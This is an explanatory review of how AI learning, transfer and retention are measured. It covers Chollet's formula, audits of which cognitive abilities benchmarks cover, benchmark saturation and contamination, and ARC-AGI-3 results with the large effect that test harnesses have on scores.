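- *Explanation*: the system says why, from a given starting state, one has to wait before a certain change can happen.
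- *Re-creation*: the system produces a model of the circuit that leaves nothing about it unexplained.

Prediction is the weakest evidence of understanding, because correlations are often enough for it. Reaching a goal requires knowing the causes, at least those the system can influence. Bieger and Thórisson want testers to use all four tests, since a system may pass any one of them without understanding much. A system might also fail despite having an accurate model of the circuit, because it can't reason backwards from an output or can't give several answers when several are possible.

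Bieger and colleagues expected explanation to be the hardest to measure, because most systems of the time produced no explanations that people could read. Language models now produce them on request, but it is hard to tell whether an explanation is true of the model. *MAAC* points out that the reasoning a model writes down may not match the computation that led to its answer. A correct explanation of the circuit is some evidence of understanding, but the model may have learned it from a textbook.

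### Chollet's measure of intelligence

What a system knew beforehand is central to the best-known definition of intelligence as learning. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. He objects to measuring skill alone because developers can buy it, either by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying enormous amounts of training data. A simplified version of his formula is:

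intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

*Skill* is the value of the performance the system reaches. *Generalisation difficulty* is how far the final test goes beyond the training examples. It is zero if a solution that fits the examples also passes the test. *Priors* are the relevant information the system had before it began the task, and *experience* is the relevant information it received while learning. The full version also averages over the courses of training that could lead to the skill.

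Suppose two systems reach a skill of 1 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and each needs 0.3 units of experience. The first began with 0.1 units of priors and scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5. The second began with 0.5 and scores 0.6 ÷ (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.75. The first scores twice as high because it reached the same skill with fewer priors.

Composite time is based on a similar idea, since it counts the robot's 60 rounds of shelf-stacking as part of its training for loading vans. Chollet would count only what those rounds taught the robot about loading vans, which is fairer but much harder to measure. He defines the quantities by the length of the shortest computer program that solves the task. No general procedure can find that program, so any practical test has to use an approximation.

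Chollet tried to avoid this problem with a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), that need only knowledge close to what people are born with, such as the idea of an object. If everyone taking a test has about the same priors and sees the same few examples, their scores reflect learning efficiency reasonably well. A system with additional relevant priors has an unfair advantage, so Chollet's method doesn't suit it. ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs the ARC-AGI tests, still defines AGI as a system that can match humans' learning efficiency.

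*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, doubts that such a broad notion as intelligence comes down to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. The formula also has no term for retention. A system that learned a card game in ten minutes and forgot it by the next morning could still get a high score. To measure learning fully, testers would have to add a measure of forgetting.

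### Models that have read much of the internet

These measures assume that the tester knows what the system knew at the start, which nobody does for a large language model. To find out how much training on contract law helped a model with tax law, a developer would have to train a second model on the same data without the contract law, and large training runs are very expensive. Even the general effects of training data are uncertain. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) describes conflicting findings from studies with different models and texts, and an unsettled debate over whether repeating a text helps.

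Researchers can measure learning better when they train the models themselves. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) trained several small and medium-sized models on about five billion tokens of Wikipedia, and measured how their recall of a fact depended on how often it had appeared in the text. The study rejected the simpler method of recording when a model first answers a question correctly, partly because the model may get the same question wrong after further training. A model may also infer the answer from related facts, so even a complete count of one fact's occurrences can leave out relevant training text.

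*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) comes close to measuring training-time transfer. The study withheld one skill from training, such as keeping the king safe in chess, and later measured how much training on that skill a model needed to learn it. Models that were better at everything else needed less. Beyond a certain level of general performance, each further unit of improvement on the study's scale reduced the training needed about tenfold for chess and web text, and fourfold for a written notation for molecules. The chess models had also picked up part of the skill before anyone trained them on it, which shows how hard it is to withhold a single skill from a general learner.

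Such experiments are starting to require less computing power. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten in one training run and found that they barely affected each other or the model's overall performance. In one experiment, they kept adjusting the training data until the model had learned a particular piece of knowledge. But their largest model had 2.7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and they trained on 210 billion tokens, far less than a leading commercial system requires.

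Testers can still measure what a finished model learns after release. Unlike a person, a frozen model can start from exactly the same state twice. A tester can let one copy practise X and then Y, let the other practise only Y, and compare them. Both copies have the same training, so any difference between them comes from X, apart from chance variation between attempts. The comparison measures training-time transfer, which is how much practice on Y the model saves by practising X first, without any estimate of priors. The model must not already be able to do the task, because a model that starts with a score of 0.9 on Y can save almost no practice. Testers therefore invent games, languages or rules.

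The comparison can't be used to calculate Chollet's ratio. An invented card game still resembles hundreds of real ones that the model has read about, so a model that learns it in five rounds may be an efficient learner or may have had very little left to learn. Comparisons with people are uncertain for the same reason, because people have also played card games but have read far less about them.

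### Proposals for testing cognitive growth

Thórisson and colleagues describe cognitive growth as improvement in the mechanisms a system uses to learn. In 2015 they suggested that methods like those used to measure transfer might also measure this growth, but they did not develop a test. One design that follows from the formulas would give a system a set of unfamiliar tasks, record which ones it can learn and how long each takes, and repeat this a year later with new tasks of equal difficulty. If the system learned the later tasks faster, that would be meta-learning. If it could also learn kinds of task that it could not learn before, however long it practised, its range would have grown. The tester would need a task theory to make the two sets equally hard, and would have to keep developers from updating the model during the year, since any improvement might otherwise come from their changes.

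Another option is to examine a system's design. For their air traffic controller, Bieger and Thórisson list five features of cumulative learning: the system should learn several tasks, learn as experience arrives, keep learning throughout its working life, build new knowledge on old, and learn from few examples. They compare these and other requirements with several existing approaches to AI, and find that only some designs aimed at general intelligence meet them. This method can be used before a system is built, but it can't show whether a finished system learns cumulatively.

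The most detailed recent proposal is the Grow-AI test. Tugui (2025), in *The Next Question After Turing's Question*, asks whether machines can grow up, and sets six criteria:

- physical and intellectual growth;
- control of entropy and gravity;
- efficient algorithms;
- sensory and affective logic;
- self-evaluation;
- wisdom.

Each criterion has a game with four scored parts. In the game for growth, the system works through ten levels of difficulty without human help. Its score is a weighted sum of progress (0.25), adapting without forgetting (0.30), stability after changes to its software or hardware (0.25), and choosing its own goals (0.20). Human evaluators rate each part from 1 to 3, and at least ten evaluators repeat the test. The overall index is the unweighted average of the six criteria. The pass mark is 2.4.

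The game for growth is suited to measuring learning over time, since it compares a system with its own earlier state and checks retention. The overall index is much less useful for this purpose, because five of its six criteria are mostly about other things, such as keeping balance or responding to emotions. If the pass mark applies to the index, a system could score 2.0 for growth and 2.5 on everything else and still pass with an average of 2.42. Evaluators would also need some way to check the main evidence, which is a journal that the system keeps about itself.

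Tugui set the weights alone and acknowledges that this may have introduced bias. The paper calls itself a draft written before any empirical validation, and gives no scores for any system.

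## Counts of what existing AI tests cover

The formulas of the 2010s let testers measure transfer and forgetting. To find out whether anyone applies such tests to leading AI systems, a few research groups have counted benchmarks and sorted them by ability. One group counted the benchmarks that companies report when they release a model, and others counted those in the research literature. The results can differ because researchers publish many tests that companies never use.

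### What companies report

Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, reviewed the release documents for three leading models from late 2025: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro. Together, the documents reported results on 37 benchmarks. Mineault and colleagues sorted these using a three-tier scheme adapted from a 2025 survey of AI agents by Liu and colleagues. The scheme ranks mental functions by how far AI has mastered or explored them.

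| Tier | State of AI | Some of the functions |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | High ability, in some cases superhuman | Visual perception, understanding and producing language, recognising faces |
| L2 | Partial progress | Planning, logical reasoning, decision-making, working memory, episodic memory, attention |
| L3 | Rarely explored | Cognitive flexibility, inhibitory control, theory of mind, self-reflection, empathy, lifelong learning |

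*Working memory* holds information in mind while a person uses it, and *episodic memory* stores particular events, such as last year's birthday party. The executive functions include *cognitive flexibility*, the ability to switch between rules, and *inhibitory control*, the ability to hold back habitual responses.

Mineault and colleagues had GPT-5.2 decide which of the functions each benchmark probes. They put each benchmark in the highest tier among its functions. Suppose a benchmark asks a model to read a shop's returns policy, plan a refund and work out what an angry customer really wants. It requires language comprehension (L1), planning (L2) and theory of mind (L3), so it counts as an L3 benchmark. They ran the classification 50 times to check whether the labels were stable.

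Nearly all the benchmarks fall in L2. The paper shows the split in a chart and gives no number for each tier in its text, but it describes the models as tested "almost exclusively" on L2 abilities. It names two clear exceptions: ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles with unfamiliar rules, which requires cognitive flexibility, and τ²-bench, a customer-support test, which requires social reasoning. These two are about 5% of the 37 benchmarks, though the paper's wording leaves room for a few less clear cases.

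Hardly any benchmark tested only L1 functions, whereas OpenAI had still reported several such tests when it released GPT-4 in 2023. Companies had therefore replaced much of their test material in under three years, as models mastered the easier functions. The new tests were harder but rarely covered L3 functions.

### Weak points of the audit

The most serious problem is that L3 is defined as the functions AI researchers have rarely explored, so the finding that few benchmarks test L3 functions is partly true by definition. The finding is still somewhat informative, because the tiers describe AI research in general, while the audit looked at what three companies chose to report. Those companies could have used the few L3 tests that researchers had written. Ranking functions by their importance in daily life or work would have been a fairer standard.

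The tiers also hide gaps within L2, which includes attention, planning and logical reasoning. A company that reported 30 benchmarks for reasoning and none for attention would get the same tier count as one that reported 15 for each. L2 also includes episodic memory, which Mineault and colleagues elsewhere name as one of the neglected abilities. The audit is therefore good evidence of a shortage of tests for abilities such as cognitive flexibility and lifelong learning, but almost no evidence either way about attention.

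Labelling the benchmarks 50 times with GPT-5.2 shows whether the labels are consistent, but not whether they are correct. If the model mislabels a test of reading speed as a test of attention, it may well do so in all 50 runs. The paper's text doesn't report how often the runs agreed, or any comparison with labels from human experts. GPT-5.2 also labelled each benchmark by what its makers designed it to measure, so the audit counts a test designed to measure theory of mind under that ability even if it really measures vocabulary.

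Labelling each benchmark by its highest tier favors the companies, because a benchmark that requires a little social reasoning among a lot of arithmetic counts fully as an L3 test. The number of L3 tests was very low even with this inflation, so the shortage is probably real, at least by the standard of these tiers.

The audit measures which tests the three companies reported. It leaves out other developers and any tests the companies ran without publishing the results. It also can't show whether anyone has written a test for a missing ability. A revised version of the paper from August 2026 cites quite a few such tests, including TRACE for continual learning, SocialMaze for social reasoning and EQ-Bench for emotional intelligence. For these abilities, at least some of the gap comes from existing tests that the three companies did not report.

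All three companies have since released newer models. They changed their tests a great deal between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and may have done so again, so we can't tell from the 2025 documents whether L3 functions are still missing from the tests of the newer models. To find out, someone would have to repeat the count, preferably with a separate total for each function.

Such a repeat could use better labelling methods. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) rates demands on 18 capabilities by level, with a written description and examples for each level. The levels distinguish benchmarks that require a little social reasoning from those that require a lot. *Benchmark Profiling* (2025) experiments on models instead of relying on descriptions. For each of ten abilities, it uses a special set of questions to find the parameters inside a model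 that matter most for that ability, then disables them to see how much a benchmark depends on them. If disabling the "arithmetic" parameters sharply lowers a model's score on a supposed reading test, the test requires arithmetic. The profiles were robust across three models. The method still assumes that the special questions measure the right ability, and it requires access to a model's internals, which companies rarely give for their best models.

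### What researchers publish

Bean and colleagues provide the largest count of published benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, mostly from 2020 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out those that didn't meet the study's criteria. Twenty-nine experts then read the remaining 522 and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark for language models or substantially changed an old one.

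Reasoning was the subject of 18.5% of the papers, or about 82. Alignment, which includes whether a model avoids harmful answers, accounted for 8.1%, and code generation for 5.7%. The review was mainly about construct validity, so it is a less direct guide to which abilities are missing, but it does show how many tests of reasoning had been published. An ability with only three published tests would also count as "tested", but would give a developer little choice.

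Bean and colleagues also measured how closely human experts agreed, which the audit of company documents didn't. Two people independently reviewed 46 of the papers, answering 30 multiple-choice questions about each. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The questions covered many features of a benchmark besides the ability it tests, so this figure doesn't directly measure agreement about abilities. But if specialists who have read the same paper agree only moderately about a benchmark's features, the labels in any count of this kind are uncertain.

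The review left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review and those published in specialised journals. It would exclude, for example, an attention test for language models published in a psychology journal, so it may undercount tests of the abilities that psychologists care about.

Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025) began a small search, reported in *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*, by listing 16 abilities from research on the brain. Seven are executive functions, in a broad sense that includes reasoning, and nine are social or emotional skills. For each ability, they looked for an existing set of questions that tests it in isolation and can be scored without human judges.

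They found suitable tests for 11 of the 16 abilities, including working memory, cognitive flexibility, planning, three kinds of reasoning and theory of mind. They also found tests for four others (emotion regulation, self-awareness, empathy and social problem-solving), but these required people to judge the answers. They found no test for inhibitory control.

The search is too small to prove that no test of inhibitory control existed, and a single data set covers little of an ability as broad as planning. But the search separates two kinds of gap that the audit combines. Cognitive flexibility and theory of mind, both L3 functions, had published tests by 2025. Momentè and colleagues were struck by how quickly tests of social and emotional skills had appeared, and warned that the tests they used might not measure the intended abilities in language models.

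### Research activity before the language-model boom

*Measuring the occupational impact of AI* (Tolan, Pesole and colleagues, 2021), an older study, shows how long some of these gaps have lasted. To find out which jobs AI research was likely to affect, a group that included Hernández-Orallo and economists at the European Commission linked 59 work tasks to 14 cognitive abilities, and those abilities to 328 AI benchmarks. They took the abilities from several sources, including the 2012 roadmap by Adams and colleagues. AI researchers linked an ability to a benchmark only if the benchmark could not be solved without it.

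They didn't simply count the benchmarks for each ability. They weighted each benchmark by how often it appeared in a large archive of papers, news and blog posts about AI. Suppose there were only three benchmarks:

- an image-recognition test that appears in 60% of the documents and requires visual processing;
- a maze game that appears in 30% and requires visual processing and planning;
- a negotiation game that appears in 10% and requires planning and social interaction.

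Visual processing then scores 60 + 30 = 90, planning 30 + 10 = 40 and social interaction 10. Visual processing has two benchmarks and social interaction has one, so the weights raise the ratio from 2:1 to 9:1. The measure is therefore closer to adoption, meaning what researchers worked on and wrote about, than to the number of tests that existed.

Between 2008 and 2018, much of the activity on AI benchmarks involved visual processing, attention and search, and understanding language. Learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning, were also common subjects. Almost none of the activity involved social interaction or metacognition. Tolan and colleagues suggested that suitable benchmarks might be lacking, and that nobody yet knew how to build agents that could handle other agents' beliefs and intentions or recognize their own limits.

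Researchers were putting almost no effort into metacognition, although the other half of their study found that most jobs use it. Across 119 occupations, it was among the most relevant abilities, along with quantitative reasoning, comprehension, communication, and attention and search. The group judged, for example, that resolving conflicts and negotiating require metacognition.

The high score for attention and search seems to conflict with Burnell and colleagues' view that attention is poorly covered. Two differences probably explain this. Tolan and colleagues combined attention with search, which AI researchers have studied since the field began. They also asked whether a benchmark requires an ability, not whether it isolates that ability. Finding a small dog in a cluttered photograph requires attention, but a system may also fail because it has never learned what that breed looks like,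 and its score won't show which was the cause. Similarly, the activity on learning and abstraction doesn't mean that anyone measured transfer or retention. Tolan and colleagues left creativity out of their 14 abilities because they considered it too general.

### How the reasoning gap closed

Quantitative and logical reasoning already attracted a good deal of activity in the 2010s, but its share was falling, as was the share for planning. The amount of work on both still grew because AI research as a whole was expanding fast, but work on vision grew faster.

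The criticism that reasoning and planning are untested is years out of date. By 2025, nearly a fifth of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed were about reasoning, and almost all the tests in companies' release documents were in the tier that contains reasoning and planning.

The new problem is that benchmarks become *saturated*, meaning that leading models score so close to the maximum that the scores no longer separate good models from better ones. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, describe a cycle in which reasoning benchmarks multiply, models catch up, and the results saturate. They attribute this to better models and, in many cases, to test questions that were probably in the training data. For example, Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, report that two models that are now old scored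 84% and 90% on BIG-Bench Hard, once a standard test of reasoning, and that researchers responded with a successor called BIG-Bench Extra Hard.

Test makers have made benchmarks harder in two ways, according to *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026). Some benchmarks demand more specialist knowledge, and others remove the need for it by setting abstract puzzles. The paper, by researchers at Meta, proposes a third way, which is to write problems that require several mental operations at once. Its benchmark has 820 such problems, of which 205 are kept private. All three approaches make the questions harder, but none requires testing what the system remembers a month later.

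Coverage is uneven even within reasoning. Mineault and colleagues point out that research has concentrated on deduction, where the conclusion follows from the premises and a computer can check it. They see much less work on *abduction*, which is coming up with an explanation for puzzling observations that nobody has proposed before. A doctor uses it when a patient's symptoms fit no diagnosis in the textbook. The revised version of their paper cites several tests of abduction, but abduction is so rare that it's hard to collect many examples.

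### Why other gaps persist

Reasoning is easier to score than most neglected abilities because many reasoning problems have one correct answer. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed used exact matching for at least part of the score, and 40.7% used nothing else. Only 13.0% used human ratings. Exact matching costs almost nothing and gives the same result every time. Free-text answers are closer to how people use AI systems, but they are harder and more expensive to score.

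This preference affects which abilities get tested. A computer can check whether a system has solved an equation, but someone has to read a reply to a grieving customer to decide whether it shows empathy. Momentè and colleagues left empathy out of their study because the existing tests of it needed human judges. Many researchers now use a second language model as the judge, and 17.1% of the benchmarks did so at least in part. This makes scoring cheaper, but testers then have to establish that the model can recognise empathy.

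Running the tests can also be expensive. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj compare four generations of tests for systems that handle images as well as text. The cost is low for recognising objects in photographs, higher for tests that connect pictures with language, higher again for those that require long chains of reasoning, and very high for tests in which an agent acts in a simulated physical world. Reliability often falls as cost rises, because ratings and judgements replace a simple percentage of correct answers. Cost and reliability therefore both give a company that wants a clear figure for a press release a reason to choose an older kind of test.

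Human baselines add another cost, and only 32.4% of the benchmarks in the review had one. A mathematics test can do without a baseline because it is obvious what a perfect score is. A score of 70% on a test of attention is much harder to interpret without knowing how people do under the same conditions. Burnell and colleagues propose testing a large, representative sample of people, who must be recruited and paid. The abilities that most need a baseline are therefore among the more expensive to test properly.

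Tests of learning are slow because their rounds have to run in order, each depending on what the system learned in the one before. A thousand mathematics questions are independent, so a tester can give them all to separate copies of a model at once and have the results the same day. For the warehouse robot, a single measure of transfer takes 210 rounds: 110 for the copy that practises on shelves first and 100 for the copy that doesn't. Ten repetitions to average out chance would take 2,100. Testing what the robot remembers after two months would take two months, and the company may have released a new model by then.

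Test makers also tend to rely on existing material. In the review, 42.6% of benchmarks reused data from earlier benchmarks, and 38.2% drew on human exams and other existing sources. Reuse saves work, but it also passes on the gaps in the older material. Exams are a particular problem because they are written to measure what students have learned, and their writers can take more basic abilities for granted. For example, they can assume that students will still recognise their own handwriting next week and can ignore a cough from the next desk. Exams therefore don't test these abilities, and neither do benchmarks built from exams.

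There is little material of any kind on some abilities. Mineault and colleagues argue that people exercise these abilities rarely, in private, or in ways that leave no record. For example, someone who doubts a conclusion and quietly checks it leaves behind only the corrected version. The internet contains millions of finished essays but far fewer accounts of how their writers noticed mistakes. This makes such abilities harder to test and harder to train a model to perform.

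### Whether progress follows the tests

Mineault and colleagues draw a broader claim from this about why AI systems are *jagged*, meaning that they do some very difficult things well but fail at others that look easy. They argue that abilities with plenty of data and tests advance while others stall. They call the neglected abilities "cognitive dark matter", after the invisible matter that astronomers infer from its gravity.

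To illustrate this, they asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, ten times each, to write a web application for practising three chess positions in which one move gives checkmate. None could do it reliably. The models produced working chessboards with pieces that a user could drag. Their most common fault was that the positions were invalid. In one, it was White's turn although Black was already in check, which can't happen in a legal game. The models could have checked the positions with chess software that the application already used. In separate sessions, the researchers gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, repeated feedback, but it kept using the same failing approach.

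Mineault and colleagues see this as a failure of metacognition and cognitive flexibility, and they thought later models might well fix this particular fault. It is fairly weak evidence for their broader claim. It is a single task, and chess is one of the best-documented games, so a shortage of chess data can't be the cause. The missing data would have to be about how people check their own work, and the experiment doesn't test that.

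They also describe how a rising score can hide an ability that hasn't improved. Suppose a long programming job has *n* steps and a system gets each one right with probability *p*. If any mistake ruins the job, the system completes it with probability *p*ⁿ. For 100 steps, that is about 37% when *p* is 99% and about 90% when *p* is 99.9%. Citing an analysis by Toby Ord, they argue that agents have come to handle longer jobs mostly by making fewer mistakes per step, whereas people also notice their mistakes and recover. But a system that made mistakes on 1% of steps and corrected nine out of ten of them would also reach about 90%. A test that records only whether the job was finished would give both systems the same score, so it can show rapid progress without measuring self-monitoring.

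The history of benchmarks offers some support for the claim. Mineault and colleagues note that handwriting and speech recognition took close to 20 years to go from the first benchmarks to human-level results, while recent benchmarks for language and reasoning took around two. But data, computing power and tests have all become more plentiful, so the faster progress doesn't show how much the tests contributed.

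The figures from Tolan and colleagues fit less well. From 2008 to 2018, the share of benchmark activity devoted to language comprehension, planning and quantitative reasoning fell slightly, while the share for vision rose. Someone who expected progress to follow the tests would have expected it in vision. But language models then made some of the field's most striking advances in comprehension and reasoning. Tolan and colleagues had warned that research activity does not necessarily predict future progress. This suggests that the supply of data may matter more than the supply of tests, since the internet held vast amounts of text regardless of whether anyone wrote benchmarks for it.

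Progress on a problem may also lead researchers to create more tests for it. Tolan and colleagues observed that problems attract more researchers when a breakthrough seems near, and fewer when they are already solved or look hopeless. Alternatively, tests and progress may both depend on how easy it is to check an answer. When a computer can verify the solution to a mathematics problem, developers can use the same check to score a model and to reward it during training. Mathematics and programming would then have many tests and rapid progress even if neither the tests nor the progress caused the other.

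Mineault and colleagues support their case with a survey of brain-imaging data, which shows that the most intensive data sets mostly concern vision and language, the functions that AI has mastered. Brain scans can't have contributed much to that mastery because, as they note, developers train models largely on records of human behaviour such as text and images. The survey is more relevant to their proposed remedy, which is to train models on recordings of how people think, including eye movements, spoken commentary and brain activity, as well as on what people produce.

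A good test could help an ability advance, because developers can hardly improve what they don't measure, and they compete on published scores. But the counts can't show how large this effect is, because they only record that tests and progress tend to occur together. Better evidence would come from an ability that was long neglected and then got a prominent test without a matching supply of new training data. ARC-AGI-2 and τ²-bench are obvious tests to examine, since companies report scores on both.

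## Experiments on learning new tasks, transfer and retention

ARC-AGI is one of the few tests of learning that AI companies use. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all published scores on it in 2025. Experiments on transfer and on *continual learning* (learning one thing after another without forgetting the earlier ones) are still found mostly in research papers.

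### Puzzles with a few examples

The first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025), consist of puzzles made of coloured grids. The test taker usually sees about three examples, each with an input grid and the output grid that the puzzle's rule produces from it. They must work out the rule and apply it to a new input, and they get two attempts.

In an easy puzzle, each input might show several blue shapes, and each output the same shapes with the largest one turned red. The test taker then gets a new grid and has to recolour the largest shape. In a harder puzzle, a shape's new colour might depend on how many holes it has, according to a key in the corner of the grid, and any shape without holes might also drop to the bottom edge. ARC-AGI-2 has more of these harder puzzles than the first version. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first version and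 about 300 seconds to solve one from ARC-AGI-2.

Language models did badly on these puzzles for years and then improved quickly. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's summary of the first version, in which GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, and OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% at the end of 2024, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Scores fell again on ARC-AGI-2. The forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* presented o3's result as evidence against very near-term AGI. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

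Some of this improvement probably came from practice on similar puzzles. ARC Prize (2025) noticed this when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The test gives the grids as numbers and mentions neither ARC nor any colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as ARC does. Its training data must have included a lot of ARC material. A developer can also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check its solutions by computer and train on the successful reasoning. The private puzzles are still secret, but they now resemble puzzles used in training. ARC Prize thought this was helping models but couldn't say by how much. In Chollet's terms, the models' priors had grown, so the same score was weaker evidence of efficient learning.

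### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The games are played on a screen of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player has up to five keys and an undo button and can click on a cell, and nothing moves until the player acts. A system is told that it is playing a game and should win, but not what winning involves. One public game resembles a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to discover which cells are the guards, what they do, and where the exit is.

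Each game in ARC-AGI-3 has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned earlier with something new. *VISTA* (2026) points out that an agent therefore has to remember what it has inferred and apply it in later levels. The benchmark thus tests retention and near transfer as well as learning, though only within one game.

The designers also needed the games to differ from each other. They checked whether a single program could solve two games and be less than half the combined length of two separate solutions. If it could, the games were probably too similar. Thórisson and colleagues raised the problem of measuring the distance between tasks in 2016, and this check is a practical answer for one small family of tasks.

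The score depends on how many actions the system takes compared with people:

level score = (human actions ÷ system's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

A system that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25% for the level. The score for a game weights each level by its number, so later levels count for more. In a hypothetical game with five levels, people need 10, 20 and 30 actions for the first three. A system completes those levels in 10, 40 and 60 actions and then gets stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or 15%.

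Squaring the ratio of human actions to the system's actions makes progress look steeper. A system that solves every level with four times as many actions as humans scores about 6%, while a successor that solves the same levels with the human number scores 100%. A test that counted only completed levels would give both full marks.

### What 100% means for people

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, but the study did not find that an ordinary person can finish all of them.

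About ten members of the public tried each game, without training, at a test centre in San Francisco. A game qualified if at least two of them finished it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for the 25 public games. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of 14 finished the hardest. Across these games, 145 of 342 attempts, or about 42%, were successful.

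The human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. People who gave up earlier don't count, so on the last levels of a hard game the baseline comes from a few strong players. To score 100%, a system must match these successful players throughout every game. OpenAI estimated from the published records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

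momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, complains that this choice of metric guarantees high human scores and punishes anything below them. The complaint is fair as regards the slogan of 100% for people against less than 1% for AI, which compares a standard set by successful players with the result of a single system. But the models of March 2026 were also far behind the average tester. The complaint adds that the score can't show superhuman performance. That is nearly true of the score, because of its cap, though anyone can still compare the numbers of actions.

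### From under 1% to 100%

The table gives results on 55 semi-private games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish but does show to companies' models during testing. The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The adapted harness uses the features a company built to manage its own model's memory.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
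|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

The November figures for the standard harness come from two posts by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. ARC Prize lists a score of 97.72% for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness. It seems to list each model's best score, so this one presumably comes from the adapted harness.

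Fable 5.2 leads under one set of conditions and GPT-6.2 Astra under the other. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI declared the AGI era based on the 99.9% score. That score and the 7.8% from July came from different harnesses as well as different models. With the harness held constant, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is still remarkable.

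### What the harness contributed

OpenAI had already shown in July how much the harness affected scores. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's researchers were puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on the games. They found that the official harness of the time deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so each turn it had to work out the game afresh from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record grew too long, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When the researchers kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

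The weights were the same in both conditions, so the experiment in effect tested retention. Much of the model's apparent inability to learn was a failure to remember what it had learned a minute earlier. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that uniform settings keep comparisons fair. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

Both scores are useful. People remember their own thoughts as they play the games, so the adapted harness is closer to the conditions under which they played. The standard harness also tests whether a model can write down what it will need later, which is a useful skill. The size of the gap is still hard to explain fully. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the reasoning setting at "none", the model scored 35.2% in the standard harness and 96.7% in the adapted one. That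 setting should leave little private reasoning to preserve, so the handling of the game's history probably matters a lot too.

Other harnesses add a strategy for playing. A team at Duke University built one using three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The model could evidently read the screen and play well once someone supplied the right approach, but that approach did not carry over to every game.

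In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happened, and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored 99% on the public games. The team reran games that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which raises the average. Scores on the public games are also poor evidence of learning, because anyone can study the games in advance. ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves.

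### Whether companies trained for the test

Claude Opus 5 was the first model to do well after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Anthropic could have trained it on similar games and notes that the company has not explained the gain.

Opus 5 led Fable 5 by about ten points on ARC-AGI-3, but the two were statistically tied on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games. Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was also far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move in a game with familiar mechanics, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one odd game could be an isolated lapse, and Ning agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole.

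Models probably became better at learning unfamiliar games in general, and improved even more at games like those in ARC-AGI-3. The rise in scores is not clear evidence that a prominent test makes an ability advance, because the test gave developers a target but they could also generate as much practice material as they wanted.

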